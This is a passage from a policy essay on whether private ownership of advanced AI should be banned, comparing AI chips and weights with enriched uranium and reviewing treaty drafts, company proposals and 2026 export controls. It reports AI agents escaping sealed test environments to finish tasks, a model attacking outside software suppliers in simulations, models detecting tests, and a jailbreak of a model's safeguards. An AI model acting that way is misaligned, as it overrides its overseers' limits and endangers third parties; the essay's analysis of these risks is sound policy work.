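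He offers nuclear weapons as a precedent. In the 1940s many people expected that every country would get the bomb unless a world dictatorship stopped them, and neither happened. But the treaty that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons let five countries keep theirs, so it is much better evidence that powerful states can restrain weaker ones than that they will restrain themselves. Thompson, who regards international law as whatever strong states are prepared to enforce, would say that nobody can enforce a ban on the United States or China, so it would last only while both governments feared the technology more than they feared each other.

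Opponents also say that such a ban would give governments too much power. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that banning one more thing would add very little to it. They add that treaties on nuclear arms didn't lead to totalitarianism, and that the ban would also stop governments from building superintelligence.

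The last point is the most persuasive. A government that takes over a laboratory and keeps its models gains a new power, while one that closes the laboratory and destroys the models only uses power it already had. Someone who fears tyranny therefore has much less to fear from a universal ban than from a state monopoly, even though both begin with government action against the company.

Their answer also depends on timing. They say a ban needn't intrude on ordinary life today, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips and a lot of electricity. They grant that if chips and methods keep improving, people might be able to train one on a laptop in ten years, so they would also restrict research into those improvements. That is a much broader ban than one on a few giant data centres. If it came too late, governments would have to either give up on enforcement or monitor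 people's laptops, which is close to Bostrom's surveillance state.

### Which danger each position guards against

People who disagree about ownership often fear different things. The table compares a state monopoly, a universal ban, and private ownership under laws such as those Cotra and Patel want.

| Danger | State monopoly | Private ownership under law | Universal ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company overpowers the state | Guards against it well | Depends on rivals and inspectors | Guards against it while the ban holds |
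| A government turns it on its own people | Makes it easier | Helps a little, if companies can refuse | Guards against it while the ban holds |
| A foreign government gets it first | Helps, by keeping pace | Helps, if companies cooperate | Depends on foreign compliance |
| Nobody can control the thing itself | Doesn't help much | Doesn't help much | Guards against it while the ban holds |

A universal ban looks best in the table only on the condition that the ban holds. If one government cheats successfully, it may get a superweapon that no other country can match. The ban also gives up the technology's benefits, which is a small loss for nerve gas but could be a very large one for AI.

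Governments have agreed to universal bans, mostly on weapons they could do without. By the time they banned chemical weapons in 1993, gas was of limited use against a well-equipped army, and the strongest states had nuclear weapons. Even then, some governments cheated. Syria, for example, joined the treaty in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them completely.

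On that record, governments would be least likely to give up AI if it became as decisive in war as Thompson and Smith expect. They might think differently if they came to believe Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could control it, because a general has no use for a weapon that is likely to kill his own side along with the enemy. The choice between a state monopoly and a universal ban on advanced AI therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether its owner could reliably control it.

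## How far an advanced AI system resembles enriched uranium

Premise 2, the claim that a particular technology is too destructive for private owners, depends on several factual questions, including whether anyone can reliably control an AI system. Amodei compared future AI with nuclear material, which American companies may own under licence. If advanced AI closely resembles enriched uranium, that precedent favours strict licensing. To justify a ban instead, supporters would have to show that AI is more dangerous than uranium, less useful, or harder to guard.

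People compare both an AI company's chips and its model weights with uranium. AI chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and developers use many thousands of them to train a model. Model weights are a file, so thieves can copy them while the company keeps the original, whereas a company loses any chips that are stolen.

| Feature | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
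|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | One bomb can destroy a city | None without a model | Disputed, and different for each model |
| Peaceful value | Electricity, ship reactors, research | Very broad | Very broad |
| Value in defence | Mostly the threat of retaliation | Runs defensive software | Finds and repairs security holes |
| Scarcity | Scarce | Scarce, with very few makers | Scarce only until somebody shares them |
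| Detection | Possible, though small plants can hide | Easy for huge data centres, hard for single chips | Very hard |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Quick and cheap |
| Acting by itself | Never | Never | Possible while a computer runs them |

### Training as a kind of enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the comparison. The researchers, several of them then at OpenAI, asked which ingredients of AI a government could hope to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because people can share them at almost no cost. Chips are easier to control because officials can count them and keep them from people, large numbers of them use a noticeable amount of power, and very few companies can make them.

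Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and plants enrich it to a low or a high level. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which ends up below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, so inspectors have a chance to notice them.

Enrichment plants get so much attention because they determine a country's breakout time, the shortest time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Something similar is true of chips:

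training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for a good chip from 2023. A company with 100,000 chips would finish in about a month. With 10,000 chips it would need more than nine months, and with 100, about 80 years. A government that knows where the big collections of chips are therefore knows roughly who could train such a model, and how soon.

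Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track AI chips much as they track uranium, with serial numbers, inspections and satellite images. They think chips may even be easier to track in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single manufacturer. By comparison, there are between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods with both civilian and military uses that are controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinates nuclear exports.

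They also admit that the comparison is inexact. Uranium is the material that a plant processes, but a chip does the processing, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. American power companies' licences cover the uranium itself, so the closest legal precedent for chips is the control of centrifuge exports, which A. Q. Khan's network evaded for years. Controls on centrifuges also don't help much against someone who already has enriched uranium.

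Haydn Belfield, one of the nineteen, developed the idea in a paper he posted online in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) applies it only to the largest training runs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Belfield thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

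His argument depends on developers continuing to improve models mainly by using more computing power. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if that stopped working, if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many separate sites. Uranium controls don't face a similar risk, because no discovery will make it possible to build a bomb from fuel enriched to only 4%.

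### How much harm a model could do

Physicists can say what a competent bomb-maker could do with a given amount of highly enriched uranium, and the answer is the same in every country and every year. There is no such measure for AI. Developers test their own models and put them into categories they defined themselves.

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a broad goal. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to customers in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

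This is the closest any company has come to saying that it owns something weapons-grade. But such statements are imperfect evidence, since a company may exaggerate a model's power to impress customers or understate it to avoid regulation. Cyberattacks are also hard to compare with bombs. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but no known cyberattack has killed nearly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb.

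The danger of mass killing is clearer in biology, though the evidence there is weaker. Anthropic has reported that its September 2026 model reaches the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which means the company thinks the model might, without safeguards, substantially help someone who wants an existing kind of weapon. The model does not reach the threshold for novel weapons, because the company doesn't think it would do much to help an attacker develop a new and worse one.

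For an AI model, passing a test about weapons is different from helping a person in a laboratory, who may spill things or contaminate samples. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site studied this kind of help by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices then attempted a series of ordinary laboratory tasks that together represent the skills needed to work with viruses.

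| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the main series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The novices with AI did better on four of the five separate tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than twice as likely.

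The percentages in the first row correspond to about four people with AI and five without. With only nine people finishing, the trial could have detected a very large effect but not a moderate one. It is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn ordinary people into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody had published a comparable trial of those by early October. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who may already have the relevant skills. Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, already knew how to handle anthrax.

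Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single terrible attack. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from any explosion. On this view, AI is likely to do harm through complicated disruptions that spread from one system to another. That may well be right, but it would make a possession ban harder to justify, because if the harm comes from millions of people using AI in ordinary ways, there may be no particular owner whose model the police should have confiscated.

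### How much people would lose

AI Frontiers correctly objects that AI, unlike a bomb, isn't itself a weapon, and that people will mostly use it in business or for military tasks such as helping officers make decisions. But enriched uranium isn't itself a weapon either, so this doesn't distinguish it from AI. The two differ mainly in how many peaceful uses they have. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector can infer a fairly short list of uses from a uranium sample's enrichment, but can't do the same for a capable model.

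A researcher who helped advise the American government on chip export controls makes the best argument against treating chips like uranium. In large quantities, he writes, uranium that still has its uranium-235 has only two main uses, making electricity and making bombs. Electricity has countless uses, but governments can control uranium by inspecting power stations, without knowing what people do with the electricity.

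AI chips resemble electricity more than enriched uranium, because a hospital, a film studio and a weapons designer could all use the same ones. To make sure nobody uses them for something dangerous, officials would have to look at what users are doing. One researcher spent months searching for a technical method that would identify only the excessively risky work and leave everyone else's privacy intact, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He fears that whoever ran strict controls on the world's chips could use them to set up a permanent dictatorship.

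Belfield describes a way to detect undeclared training runs. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The method could catch a company that secretly trains a large model, but it wouldn't show whether a customer is using a declared data centre to design a medicine or a poison.

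The privacy objection is strong against policing what people do with chips, but weaker against policing who may assemble 100,000 of them. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt small amounts of computing power from the rules and to control chips only where a risk justifies acting in advance. The critic accepts some export controls, as well as rules that require sellers to know who their customers are, but he opposes a system strict enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere.

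Weights are more awkward than chips here, because the useful model and the dangerous one can be the same file. Power station fuel enriched to 4% can't explode, whatever its owner does, and BWXT can dilute highly enriched uranium into fuel. Developers can't yet remove a model's dangerous abilities as reliably. A model that is good at repairing security holes is also good at finding them, so companies add filters and train the model to refuse. These safeguards are more like a lock on the uranium than dilution, and someone who has the weights can often remove them.

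### Whether it helps the defender

Enriched uranium doesn't directly protect a country against someone else's bomb. The country can build its own bomb and threaten to retaliate, but this won't deter a cult that wants to die.

AI can protect people more directly. A hospital can use a model to find and fix security holes in its network before an attacker uses them. Gibbons mentions that Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, with a limited group so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems. Such defensive uses are a good reason not to ban private possession of everything that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Most banks, hospitals and power companies in the United States are private, and if the state had a monopoly on these models, they would have to rely on the government to defend their networks.

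But this isn't a reason to give everyone the models. If Anthropic's limited release worked, it was because defenders got the model before attackers. If everyone had received it on the same day, a well-run bank might have repaired its software within hours, while a small hospital with old equipment might have taken months.

Defence is even slower in biology. A company can send a software fix to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to develop and make, and people then have to agree to take it. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more as dangerous capabilities spread, but suggest defenders might use their much greater computing power to offset other disadvantages. The answer probably differs by danger, so a single rule for "dangerous AI" could be too strict for computer security and too lenient for biological threats.

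### How scarce it is and how easily inspectors can find it

AI Frontiers argues that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium, though computing power comes closest. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that tens of firms in several countries develop AI. It therefore recommends norms of responsible behaviour, drawing on lessons from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, rather than trying to lock the technology down.

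Belfield counts the five to ten companies that can afford the largest training runs, while the *Bulletin* counts the dozens that can make a good model somewhat behind the best. The number of companies a ban would have to cover depends on whether models a year or two behind are dangerous too.

Scarcity also declines over time. Sastry and colleagues expect a capability that only rich developers have at first to spread slowly to people with fewer chips, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, and a legal threshold at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Uranium controls would have the same problem if the purity needed for a bomb fell every year while the legal limit stayed at 20%. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on computing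 power may delay people's access to a capability but not prevent it.

Some dangerous models may never need many chips, so controls on large data centres would miss them. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example, and warn more generally about narrow models that need little computing power.

The equipment used to train the largest models may be easier to find than the equipment used to enrich uranium. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours for each unit of enrichment work, and a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 5,000 units. A plant that produced that much in a year would draw about 30 kilowatts on average, as much as two dozen American homes. Belfield's 5-gigawatt training run for 2030 would draw more than 150,000 times as much. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Western governments didn't expose it publicly until 2009. A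 5-gigawatt data centre would be very difficult to hide that way, if only because of the power lines and the heat.

Once inside a facility, inspectors can check uranium enrichment much more easily than AI training. They can wipe a surface with a cloth, and a few microscopic particles may show enrichment beyond the level the plant declared. AI training leaves no similar residue in a data centre to show what was trained there.

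Sastry and colleagues admit that chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, because they aren't radioactive. This difference may matter less than it seems, since highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation and a smuggler can shield it. But a suitcase could hold a substantial part of the uranium needed for a bomb and only a tiny part of the chips needed for a large training run.

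### What copying changes

Sastry and colleagues name the release of model weights as another significant limit of their comparison. Nuclear weapons have no quite similar precedent. People have long been able to learn a good deal about how bombs work, and Libya even had drawings of one, but the drawings were no use without the material. Somebody who downloads a model's weights has in effect downloaded the enriched uranium, because the difficult step of training is already done. With a moderate knowledge of machine learning, he can use a model that only a very rich company could have trained.

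The difference between training a model and using it is enormous. By a standard approximation, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, and producing *T* tokens with it takes about 2 × *N* × *T*. Using the model therefore takes

*T* ÷ (3 × *D*)

of the computing power that went into training it. If the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and a criminal needs 100 million tokens of help with his project, he needs about one 450,000th of the computing power that the developer used. He still needs some good chips, because a large model won't run on an ordinary laptop, but he needs nothing that a satellite would notice.

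Copying a model is easy too. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could send it to another country in under 15 minutes. Companies don't usually publish the size of their best models, so the real time may be longer, but it would still be much shorter than the months Leonid Smirnov spent taking uranium home from Podolsk.

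Better accounting would have caught Smirnov, and governments have largely relied on it to protect uranium since. It works much less well for a model's weights, because a thief can copy them without removing anything, so the company has to detect the copying itself. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and its own employees from stealing its weights. Companies have had strong reasons to improve since then, and may have done so.

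The Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea* reports a similar argument from a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article. People can trace and count the materials for a bomb, but they can copy, transfer and adapt an AI model. Adaptation matters for the law as well as for safety, because a ban on possessing one particular file would be easy to evade. Changing a few of the file's trillion numbers would produce a different file that works just as well. Legislators had much the same problem when they defined the smallpox virus.

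Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied, so a mistaken release is permanent. When police in Prague recovered uranium from a car, nobody else had that material. If a company publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous, a court can order the company to take them down, but it can't get back the copies people have already made. Publication also lets anyone with the right hardware hold the model, so even a tiny chance of misuse by each holder could add up to a near certainty that someone will misuse it.

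### A thing that acts without being told

Enriched uranium stays in a vault unless someone removes it. However dangerous it is, a person has to decide to misuse it, and the law can try to deter that person, monitor them or disqualify them from possessing it.

Gibbons compares AI with "surety", the American military's standard for nuclear weapons. The weapons must be safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody steals them or launches them by accident. She thinks surety looks much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI, because armies keep warheads behind fences, while AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, because leaving it helped them with their assigned task.

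The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since tested a pre-release version of Astra for this kind of behaviour in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked software suppliers outside the scope of its task without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

A simulation without filters can't show how often Astra would do this in normal use, and a simulated target may be easier to attack than a real one. But the result suggests that making a model more capable doesn't automatically make it more obedient. Even a very low rate would matter with enough use. If customers started a million similar tasks a day and the model misbehaved in one of every 100,000, that would be ten times a day.

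Supporters of a ban can reply to critics of the uranium comparison that AI does differ from uranium, but that some of the differences make it more dangerous. Licensing works partly by keeping uranium away from people who might misuse it. If an AI system can do harm even when its owner is honest, sober and well trained, a background check on the owner won't prevent that harm. If the system could also copy its own weights to computers elsewhere, its owner might be unable to stop it even after noticing what it had done. Such a system would need stricter control than uranium, or perhaps nobody should have it at all.

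This reply is a good one, but its force depends on how often such behavior occurs and how well engineers can prevent it. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer's staff can switch it off. Gibbons wants stricter security for test environments, and says governments may also need to delay the release of more capable models and strictly limit AI that improves itself. A company could accept all of these measures and still keep its models. The case for banning possession is much stronger if the danger remains after the best precautions, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believes about superintelligence. That case applies equally to governments and companies, since a model that ignores its instructions would do so whoever owns it.

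### Whether the nuclear record is worth copying

Even if AI were exactly like uranium, the control of uranium may not have been successful enough to serve as a model. The *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian translation, argues that people who want to copy the nuclear system overestimate how well it has worked.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today. For many of the countries that stopped, the article gives reasons other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. Sweden and Switzerland gave up largely because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, Pakistan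 and North Korea were determined to get nuclear weapons and succeeded.

Luck also helped. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American officials planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

These are good reasons to doubt that a treaty modelled on the nuclear one would stop a determined government from building advanced AI. They are less relevant to a ban on private possession, because all the examples are governments. Sastry and colleagues point out that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years, and they think the system of control probably deserves some of the credit. Their claim is modest enough that most of the *Foreign Affairs* article doesn't undermine it, though nobody can tell how much is due to the law and how much to the difficulty of making a bomb.

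The article's more damaging objection to the comparison is that governments designed the first nuclear weapons and have controlled them ever since, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, and do so faster than governments can write rules. In 1946 Congress could give the government a monopoly on nuclear material without taking much from anyone. A legislature that did the same with AI would be taking the main product of some of the richest companies in the world, with many millions of customers.

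Congress also acted a year after Hiroshima, when no one needed to be persuaded that the danger was real. AI has had no comparable event, according to the article. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission, but these incidents did no large-scale damage and seem remote to most people. The lack of a disaster makes a ban less likely to pass, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small, since most of the scientists who worried about the atomic bomb in 1944, before it had been used, were right to worry.

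LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Their advice suits a law on private possession better than a worldwide ban, because such a law is mostly a domestic matter.

### Where this leaves premise 2

The evidence does not show that private possession of today's models is intolerable. Amodei's "perhaps relatively soon" is about the strongest claim it supports. The cyber results are alarming, but the same models are among the best tools for defence, and the only randomised laboratory trial in biology is too small and too old to be conclusive. The case for a ban would be much stronger if a larger trial with current models showed that novices could do what now takes years of training, or if models kept attacking outsiders despite every precaution.

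If a future model met that standard, its ability to act without instructions and the impossibility of recalling a published copy would both favour a ban over a licence. The scarcity of chips would make the ban easier to enforce against anyone trying to train another such model. The main argument against a ban is that AI has a much wider range of peaceful uses than uranium, and people would lose the benefits of those uses every day in exchange for protection against a disaster that might never come.

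The timing of a possession ban matters more for AI models than for uranium because models can be copied. While one company has the only copy of a dangerous model, the government knows who holds it, and a ban could work about as well as it does for plutonium. After a million people have downloaded the model, the police would have to search their computers, and the ban would resemble a ban on atomic bombs that anyone can make in a kitchen. A government has decades to correct a lax rule on uranium, but it may have only until somebody publishes a model's weights to correct a lax rule on AI. It would also have to identify the dangerous models without a measure comparable to the percentage of uranium-235.

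## What a ban on private AI capabilities would forbid

A legislature that wanted to ban the most dangerous AI would have to base the ban on something officials can count or test. It could forbid large collections of chips, large training runs, the weights of particular models, or any system that scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Each choice would criminalize a different group of people, including some who have nothing dangerous.

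### Chips, training runs, weights and tests

| What the law forbids | How officials measure it | How people get round it | How progress weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips above a number | Speed compared with a standard chip | Splitting chips between sites | Better methods need fewer chips |
| Training runs above a limit | Total arithmetic operations | Underreporting, or improving an existing model | The same number of operations produces a better model |
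| Weights of certain models | Comparing files with a list | Altering the file | New models aren't on the list |
| Systems with dangerous abilities | Trials of what the system can do | Finding a lenient tester | New techniques bring out abilities that testers missed |

A common unit for counting chips is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that can do 989 trillion operations a second. A newer chip that is three times as fast counts as three. A limit set in this unit accounts for faster hardware but not for better training methods, which get more out of the same chips. An owner might keep ten chips in each of several buildings and connect them, so the law has to define when separate machines count as one cluster. A chip limit would also restrict owners who aren't training AI models, such as a company that uses its chips to forecast the weather.

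In the cannon example, training a model corresponded to manufacture and keeping its weights to possession. A limit on training compute therefore bans manufacture, but it doesn't outlaw keeping an existing model, however dangerous. A developer can also improve an existing model with a much smaller training run, so the law needs a separate, lower limit for such runs.

A ban on model weights would be the closest to an ordinary possession ban. Police could compare a suspect's files with a list of forbidden models. Because even a trivial change to a model produces a different file, the list would have to cover anything derived from a forbidden model, and prosecutors would have to prove where the suspect's file came from. Someone would also have to keep adding new models to the list, as officials do with pathogens.

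A danger test comes closest to what legislators care about, but a developer has to make a model before anyone can test it. If the test showed the model was dangerous, the developer would immediately be breaking the law, unless the law gave it time to delete the model or hand it over. Tests also miss some capabilities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) notes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

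The size of a computer or AI model can also be a misleading guide to its danger. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes two researchers who in 2021 changed an AI drug-discovery program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals, which is much harder than listing them. But a limit on chips or training compute strict enough to cover that laptop would also cover nearly every computer in the world.

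### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted in detail the international ban he wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would bind governments, which would have to impose its limits on every company and person in their territory.

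| Activity | Amount | Rule for a private holder |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping connected chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | No declaration |
| Keeping connected chips | More than 16 | Declared site and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No approval |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance |
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10²³ | Banned |

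Article I forbids developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No court could safely test whether a system met that definition. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the developer intended, much as they don't have to prove that the defendant planned to use the weapon in the possession cases Dubber criticised.

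Under Article IV, a developer who plans a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations has to hand over all the code, give inspectors access to all the data, and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve the run in writing. Officials can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The outright ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, well below what companies already use. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that many in 2023. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will make small runs more powerful.

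Article V gives owners 120 days to get every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast enough connection, or work together over a network. Owners may not split a cluster to avoid the rule. They must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

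Governments wouldn't have to own the chips. A large data centre could stay in place under its current owner, with inspectors monitoring it. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as many companies already do with computing rented from a cloud provider. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own enough chips to have to declare them.

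Articles VI and VII cover the chips from the factory to the data centre. Sales would normally be allowed within the coalition but not outside it. Inspectors could install cameras and measure power use, and if they still couldn't tell what the chips were being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

Article VIII is much more intrusive, because it restricts what people may study. It covers research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Where officials prohibit such research outright, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Article IX requires penalties for breaking the research rules, and suggests that officials interview AI researchers and track where they work. Article X protects people who report violations, cancels any contract that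 forbids them to speak, and offers them asylum abroad. Article XII lets governments sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort.

Even so, the treaty leaves ownership of existing model weights mostly unrestricted, while banning superintelligence for everyone and requiring licenses to possess large clusters. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from running those whose weights are public.

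That concession is reasonable only if the existing models aren't too dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would be more invasive. They wrote this before OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its "Critical" category for cyberattacks. If that category means what OpenAI says it means, a treaty signed now might need stricter rules on possession than their draft contains.

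### Blocking a release and leaving the model

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) sets out the details of Amodei's plan for blocking dangerous releases. Its obligations apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore be a crime under the draft treaty but wouldn't bring a company under Anthropic's plan.

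A covered company would publish a report on its risks every six months and let an independent evaluator examine its best models. It would have 15 days to tell the government about serious incidents, such as the theft of its weights. If its models still posed a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offers possible limits on the agency's power, such as requiring it to win a lawsuit before acting and letting it act only on a listed violation, not on its own opinion of the risk.

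Anthropic's plan is much weaker than a uranium licence. BWXT needs permission before it can have highly enriched uranium, whereas a company under Anthropic's plan could train any model it liked and keep the weights. Anthropic counts storing a model as a possible source of catastrophe, but none of its proposed remedies would make a company delete one. The plan relies on good security, which protects against theft but helps less with a model that its own developer can't control.

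Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted when the plan came out that a company proposing strict rules would invite accusations of trying to lock in its own lead. The plan's thresholds weaken that charge because they exempt small competitors. But a power to block releases would hurt a large developer that gives away its weights more than one that sells access, because the seller can add safeguards after a bad test, while users of published weights can often remove them.

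*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025, also leaves advanced AI with private companies. Its non-proliferation measures aim to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smugglers, companies would guard their model weights, and developers would build safeguards into their models, much as American law treats the uranium at BWXT's plants.

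### The export controls of June 2026

The American government has already taken a company's best models off the market without a law written to allow this. Early in the summer, the White House issued an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI. A few days later, it restricted two Anthropic models, a move that critics called licensing under another name, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts.

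The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. Only selected customers could use Mythos. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

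The government said that somebody had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what this meant. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the trick could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the trick had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. The evidence wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

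The legal basis was also unclear. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used its power to require an export licence by letter, without the usual public consultation. He considers three things the letter might have controlled:

- **Weights.** These fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. The rule would mainly have hit foreign employees, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.
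- **Dangerous answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- **Any use of the model.** It is doubtful that using software over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to make it one.

The government first restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and agencies, then relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to show the government future models before releasing them, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious such a trick is.

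The letter never forbade Anthropic to possess its models. It worked so fast because the company had the only legal copies and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the same letter would have achieved almost nothing. The episode also shows why a licensing law needs written standards. Two days before it lost two of its models, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with a fair process and on grounds that a court could check. Rozenshtein similarly concludes that Congress should set the rules if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

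### When restricting a capability is worth it

Anderljung and Hazell offer a general test for restrictions like these. They divide misuse into stages: a person gets the ability to do harm, uses it, and hurts somebody, and then others respond. Society mostly acts late, by limiting the damage and punishing the culprit, because by then it is much easier to tell a criminal from everyone else. They think restricting the capability makes the most sense when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is very large, and the restriction can stop misuse without stopping much else.

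To compare the harm prevented with the benefit lost, they multiply two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm ÷ average benefit)

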